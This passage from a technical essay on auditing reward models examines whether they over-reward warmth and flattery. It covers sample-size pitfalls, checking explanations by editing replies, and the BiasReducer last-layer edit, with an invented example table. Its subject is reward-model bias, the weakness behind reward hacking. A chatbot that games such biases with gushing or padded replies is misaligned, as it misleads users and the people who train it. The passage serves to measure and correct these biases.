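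The opposite problem is that the top scores may be nearly equal. If the versions from +2 to +5 all score within 0.1 of one another, a difference as trivial as a comma may decide their order. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that people would prefer the highest of these to the lowest is at most about 52%. Such a reward model hardly rewards gushing, though it doesn't discourage it either. The test should therefore also report the difference in score between the highest-scoring version and the author's.

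#### Too few requests

Authors who write the same words want different things, so the overshoot will vary a lot from one request to the next. If its standard deviation is two steps, the 95% margin of error on the average is about ±0.8 with 25 requests and ±0.2 with 400. An average overshoot of 0.4 steps could easily be chance with only 25 requests. Twenty requests from one author give less information than twenty from different authors, because one person's taste affects them all.

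A large test could still be narrow. A researcher who tested four hundred requests about work emails would learn little about drama in stories or detail in explanations, and so would need a graded scale for each quality. The choice of reward models could also narrow the test. Several of the models in earlier sections come from Skywork, and models that learned from similar data may share errors. Agreement among ten such models would not show that reward models in general over-read requests.

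### Changing the suspected cause

If a reward model did overshoot, the next step would be to change the suspected cause and see whether the peaks move as expected.

He et al. offer one way to do this. They trained a language model to suggest why a reward model had scored one reply above another, and checked each suggestion by editing the two replies. If the suggested reason is friendly wording, for example, an editing model adds it to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

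Most explanations failed. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks 38% of the time, and those from the best specially trained explainer passed 45% of the time. So a plausible explanation of why a gushing email scored highest is weak evidence until someone edits the email and scores it again.

When He and colleagues grouped the explanations for RM-Mistral-7B, common patterns included a preference for friendly, validating language and a preference for plain answers with little embellishment. Both can be true if the preference depends on the request. A researcher could test this by making the same edits to responses under requests for more friendliness and requests for less. If adding a compliment raised the score by the same amount each time, the reward model's preference for compliments would not depend on the request.

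#### Editing the last layer

*BiasReducer* changes the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues removed a direction linked to padding from h, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a score. *BiasReducer* instead edits w, the weights that the last layer puts on those numbers. The method estimates a direction C in which h tends to move as a quality such as length increases, and then replaces w with

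w − λ((w·C) / (C·C))C

At λ = 1, this removes all of the weight that w puts on that direction, and smaller values remove part of it. For each quality, the method uses the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons within a set limit.

The qualities tested include length, confidence, flattery and emoji use, but not warmth. To test warmth, a researcher could estimate C from the graded emails, use it to edit the reward model, and score all the versions again. If C represents warmth in the same way for every request, the edit removes a fixed amount of credit for each step in warmth. If the scores also fall equally steeply around each peak, every peak moves the same distance towards coldness.

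In the middle row of the invented example, over-reading is 0.9 steps and the fixed taste is 0.4. The people who wrote the requests still want 2.1 and −2.1.

| Edit | Peak for "a bit friendlier" | Peak for "a bit less friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 (overshoot +1.3) | −2.6 (overshoot −0.5) |
| Moves each peak by 0.4 | 3.0 (overshoot +0.9) | −3.0 (overshoot −0.9) |
| Moves each peak by 1.3 | 2.1 (overshoot 0) | −3.9 (overshoot −1.8) |

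The smaller edit removes the fixed preference and leaves both kinds of request equally over-read. The larger edit looks like a complete success in a test that uses only requests for friendlier emails, but it makes the results much worse for the other kind of request.

The published results for *BiasReducer* don't rule out this possibility. On the Arena pairs in which users had rejected the longer reply, the edits raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. Any change that favoured shorter replies would raise accuracy on these pairs, even one that hurt users who wanted more detail.

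An audit also needs a comparison to show whether the particular edit mattered. He and colleagues included one when they retrained RM-Mistral-7B on replies that contained the biases they had found. The model's accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting the biases. The equivalent check for an edit to the last layer is to remove a random direction and see whether the peaks stay roughly where they were.

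Edits to a reward model can affect the chatbots trained against it. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, a small Qwen model's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training against the original RM-Mistral-7B, and 285 after training against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from training against the edited version slightly higher, at 4.5 out of 10 against 4.3. The same comparison would work for warmth if each chatbot were asked for more friendly and less friendly emails, and people placed the results on the graded scale.
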